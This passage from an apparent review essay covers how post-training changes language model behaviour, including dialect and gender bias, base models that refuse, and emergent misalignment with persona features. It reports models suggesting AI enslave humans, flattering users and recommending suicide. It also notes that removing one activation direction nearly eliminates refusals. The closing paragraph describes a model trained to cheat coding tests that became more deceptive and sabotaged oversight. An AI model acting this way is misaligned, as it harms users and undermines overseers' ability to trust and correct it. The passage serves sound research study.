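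Even reinforcement learning towards good principles doesn't always preserve the benefit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lied less on factual questions after training on constitutional documents and example conversations, but that its rate of lying returned close to the original after reinforcement learning based on the constitution.

### Concern for animals

Claude and o4-mini went through long training that already included a lot of material about AI safety, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a few more documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose a value that ordinary safety training mostly ignores, empathy for non-human beings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents claiming that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop this empathy.

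The researchers then asked 26 questions about farming, wildlife and similar subjects, and another model graded whether the answers considered animals' interests. The model trained on documents scored 77%, while a model trained on a similar number of questions with animal-friendly answers scored 40%. The documents contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the difference in scores doesn't show that documents are a better format.

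Another of their experiments, closer to the hypothesis about AI characters, compared documents that link concern for animals to AI with documents that recommend animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first kind made the model's answers noticeably more considerate of animals. This suggests that a model learns something from text about how AIs behave that it doesn't learn as well from text that just promotes the same value. The documents also made the model's answers more compassionate towards people, even though they never mentioned people.

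The advantage of the documents over the question-and-answer data didn't last. After 2,500 ordinary training conversations on unrelated subjects, the two models scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both scored about 52%. Tice and colleagues found more durable effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training might explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. But in their experiment on the link to AI, which started from a base model, ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced the effect. The amount of text could matter more, since even the late versions of the 6.9-billion-weight models trained on about a hundred times as many tokens of synthetic documents.

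However, more text doesn't protect a model if later training contradicts that text. In the harbour experiment, a model with about 110 billion weights was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 example voyages where both rules agreed. It followed the charter in 90% of cases where the rules differ. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%.

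The training loss helps explain why so few examples were enough. The charter and the cheapest-crew rule predict 8,028 of the answers equally well, so the loss favours one rule over the other only on the 164 answers where they conflict, and all of those follow the cheapest-crew rule. In conversation, the model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

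## What post-training removes, hides or adds

An ordinary assistant can write one thing about a subject and act differently in a particular case, like the harbour model, which endorsed a charter it mostly no longer followed. Post-training can leave such a gap by changing what the assistant writes about the subject more than how it acts.

Researchers study what post-training changes by giving the same test to a base model and its assistant version. The two share their pretraining, so any difference must come from post-training or from how each responds to the prompt. For example, a base model may continue a question with more questions, while an assistant answers it. Companies often keep the base models behind their chatbots private, so many studies compare successive assistants instead. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in much more than post-training.

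### Praise for a group and prejudice against its dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, and compared the traits the models associated with the writer of each. The prompts didn't mention race.

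The models linked African American English with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy", but their associations were more positive when a prompt named African Americans. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) notes that this gap was especially wide in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Post-training seems to have made models less likely to insult a group when it is named, but no less likely to describe a writer negatively for using that group's dialect. Raters will mark down an insult to a named group, but a low opinion of one anonymous writer doesn't look racist by itself, so they may never have penalised the association with dialect.

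*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They generally rated the dialect versions as less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive. The differences grew when the models saw both versions together.

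A five-point scale may hide small differences when a model rates each tweet alone. If its ratings lean towards 3.4 for one version and 3.1 for the other, it may give both a 3, but it could give them a 4 and a 3 when comparing them directly. Showing two texts together may also prompt the model to distinguish between them. Either way, the result matters for hiring tools that rank applicants. The amplification was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

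Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, which seems to contradict the earlier finding about naming race. The difference may arise because post-training covered the label "African American" much more thoroughly than the name of a dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not reliably when they compared the two versions directly.

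### Refusing and "correcting" dialect speakers

Haq and Saldías studied how assistants treat the user, rather than how they judge a writer. They paired each of 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia with six kinds of instruction and collected 26,628 responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Some instructions stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or White. Others stated no identity but were written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

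Stating an identity made refusals more common, and for Black users it also made the answers less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Writing in dialect almost eliminated refusals and made the answers slightly more similar to Wikipedia than standard English did. But these answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. The researchers conclude that safety training makes models react too strongly to explicit identity words.

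That is plausible, but the prompts differed in other ways. The African American English instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which is both very informal and in dialect. An equally informal instruction in standard English would have helped separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. The low refusal rate also doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a model can complete someone's request and still produce negative judgments of them.

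Models also tend to replace African American English with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six assistants with 14 to 70 billion weights, using 17,479 tweets and their translations into standard English. All six generally preferred standard English, even after text in dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Features of sentence structure, such as the double negative in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference most strongly.

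A good predictor should usually continue a dialect passage in dialect, because the same person is still writing. The models' preference for standard English may come partly from the test, since Gemini wrote the standard versions and people wrote the originals, and language models often predict machine-written text more easily. Adding a dialect vector to the activations made the models match the user's dialect more often, which suggests that they had learned to write it but gave it too little weight.

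All six models had gone through post-training, so these results don't show whether pre-training, post-training or both are responsible. Haq and Saldías cite Deas and colleagues, who found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training sets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove so much of it. They also cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score answers during post-training, were about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often preferred standard English.

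### Did gender discrimination only change form?

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) argue in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* that safety training in OpenAI's models changed the form of gender discrimination instead of reducing it. They collected 450,000 continuations of openings such as "Women can", "Men should not" and "Why are people so" from models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They tested GPT-5 both with and without a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's text.

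When the continuations were grouped by topic, 15 topics had "rape" or "raped" among their main words. All 15 came from models up to text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, and none came from GPT-4 or GPT-5. This is a large reduction in explicit sexual violence, though the cause is unclear.

Wyer and colleagues base much of their case for a transformation on how GPT-5 wrote about breast cancer. Without a system prompt, the model mentioned the disease in 701 of 10,000 responses to openings about men and in none of the responses to openings about women. Toxicity classifiers rated the texts harmless. The researchers say that GPT-5 framed breast cancer as a men's rights debate and erased it from text about women.

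Their own example supports a simpler explanation. Given only "Men can", GPT-5 listed things the user might want to ask, including whether men can get breast cancer. People ask this because the answer may surprise them, while few need to ask it about women. The test gave half a sentence to a chatbot built to respond to requests, so GPT-5 often guessed what the user wanted to ask, whereas GPT-2 continued the sentence.

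Several of the differences shrank when GPT-5 had a system prompt with instructions to complete sentences. For example, the share of responses about women that mentioned men had exceeded the share of responses about men that mentioned women by 40.9 percentage points, and this gap fell to 8.8 points.

A human check also weakens the claim. The researchers had people judge a sample that included texts one classifier had rated sexist and another harmless. Of these texts, the human judges found 76.9% of those from GPT-2 demeaning or stereotyped, compared with 69.2% from GPT-3, 0% from GPT-4 and 8.3% from GPT-5 without a system prompt. None of the breast cancer texts they checked was demeaning. Wyer and colleagues reply that the harm lies in the overall distribution, not in any single text. This is possible in principle, but it doesn't make the breast cancer example convincing.

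They also report that newer models tended to show larger differences in regard (how a text makes a group look), with a correlation of 0.55 between difference and release date (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.81). The measure ignores which group the text favors, and GPT-4 wrote less negatively about women than about men, which they treat as overcorrection. The trend therefore isn't evidence of growing harm to women.

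The study comes closest to isolating a stage of post-training when it compares two GPT-3 models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on example answers and added reinforcement learning from human feedback for text-davinci-003. The difference in regard was 0.084 for text-davinci-002 and 0.019 for text-davinci-003. The study shows that a toxicity score can miss unequal treatment, but not that discrimination survived in another form.

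### Base models that refuse

Base models already have some of an assistant's good behaviour. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones.

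The base models may have learned from ChatGPT transcripts online. Qwen and Gemma both came out after ChatGPT, and their developers may also have added other data to the web pages they collected or filtered them. Commenters pointed out that the pretraining data for Qwen 2, the next version, included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models, and that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's data.

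LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Some responses claimed not to understand the request. The scoring looked for openings such as "I cannot", so it could have counted some responses as refusals when the model was unable to do what was asked.

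Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text, refused only 13% of requests. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every request, though again many of the refusals looked incompetent. One commenter wasn't surprised that base models refuse, since assistants commonly refuse instructions, especially harmful ones. Another agreed and added that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples.

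In Qwen and Gemma, removing a single direction from the models' activations almost eliminated refusals in both the base and chat versions. The same method didn't work in LLaMA's base model. Base models can refuse without training on chat transcripts, but transcripts in the newer data may explain why newer base models refuse so much like chatbots. LLaMA is also a weaker model, which could account for some of the difference. Training matched base models with and without the transcripts would show more clearly what the transcripts contribute.

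### Bad code and a bad character

If pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of character, a small amount of later training might bring out the wrong one. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case, which the researchers first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before the training. In some answers, it proposed that AI should enslave humans.

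Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

The persona account holds that the training makes the model more likely to write as a malicious character it learned to predict in pretraining. The Bayesian formula for in-context learning shows why this could affect unrelated questions. Suppose a model starts with these probabilities for who is writing the answers:

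| Writer | Starting probability | Chance of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | nearly 1 | 5% |
| Generally malicious assistant | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| Assistant malicious only in code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% |

Each insecure answer makes either malicious assistant 18 times as likely as before, relative to the ordinary one. After five answers, the generally malicious assistant is nearly 1,900 times as likely as the ordinary one. It remains 1,000 times as likely as the assistant that is malicious only in code, however many examples follow, because both are equally likely to write insecure code. If a teacher has asked for insecure examples, an ordinary assistant would write them too, so the examples are not evidence of malice.

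Harmless training data can have a similar effect. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then wrote as if it were the 19th century even on unrelated subjects, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography but were individually harmless, such as a taste for Wagner. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

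### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text, then used it to compare GPT-4o's features before and after the model was trained on bad advice or insecure code.

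From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested them by steering. Ten of these affected misalignment most strongly. Increasing any of the ten made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better. The most effective was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were linked to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

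Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so it couldn't have taught the model in detail how a villain talks. Yet some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning, which supports the idea that the training drew on something the model already had.

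Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text behind these features. They studied four public models and found that steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the features causing misalignment. The matching pages often described villains, domination or abuse, and many of those that activated the sarcasm features had a mocking tone but covered different subjects.

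Training models on the human-written pages didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the pages raised misalignment to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% in the same model. The subject of the pages therefore matters, but so does the format or the machine-written style.

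Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training connects an existing persona to the assistant's role. But they couldn't check the models' real pretraining text, and they didn't retrain the models without the villains. Their search shows which pages resemble the features, so it is only indirect evidence of where the models learned them.

### Rivals to the persona account

Nadaf contrasts the persona account with one in which broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation, because the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. To test the two accounts, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers after instructions describing a reckless speaker and a cautious one, and used the difference in activations to define a small persona subspace.

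Blocking this subspace during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. These results suggest that the persona existed before the bad training. However, blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it isn't surprising that misalignment didn't spread. Nadaf also started from an assistant model, so the persona could have come from post-training.

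In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar prompts. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. Models misbehaved more on closer prompts, and the rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the effect on average.

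If the training simply switched the model to an evil persona, distance shouldn't matter much. Li and colleagues therefore compared models trained on insecure code with the same models when told to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The correlations were:

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
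| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The trained models are much more consistent, which is good evidence against a complete switch of character. But the comparison is less clear than the averages suggest, because Olmo showed the same pattern when told to be evil as it did after training.

The simple Bayesian example predicts malice everywhere, but real models give mostly ordinary answers. A persona could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data, so the two accounts can be combined. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the character will be, or whether it fully explains the behaviour.

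### Faults that post-training adds

Post-training can also create or worsen faults, such as overconfidence. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated in OpenAI's tests, but the post-trained version was noticeably less so.

A simple reward can produce this change. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. Next-token prediction does best by giving the first answer a probability q of 0.7. If training instead gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the expected reward is

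0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model should then always give the first answer, and its probabilities no longer show that it could be wrong. Saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good. A reward that penalised confident mistakes would change this.

Preference training can lead to flattery in a similar way. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers and, 55% of the time, choose the one that agrees with the user. A reward model that learns this preference gives agreement a bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A common training objective maximises reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, and its optimal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, a model that started out agreeing half the time would agree about 88% of the time. A small preference for standard English in a reward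 model could grow in the same way.

This calculation shows how post-training could add flattery, but not how much of a particular chatbot's flattery came from post-training. People flatter each other in letters and interviews, so a base model may already have learned to flatter to some extent from such text. Comparing the base model and the chatbot on the same conversations would show how much post-training added.

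Wang and colleagues found that a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised it. OpenAI had filtered refusals out of the model's post-training data and then rewarded the model for answering every request. The researchers think this training probably caused the behavior, and they found that further training on harmless human-written text made it worse.

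A base model may have learned from public code how to write a program that passes a test without solving the problem, but it has no reward to game until reinforcement learning rewards it for passing. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it also became more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. It still scored 0% on their main test for emergent misalignment, but its toxic persona feature became more active.
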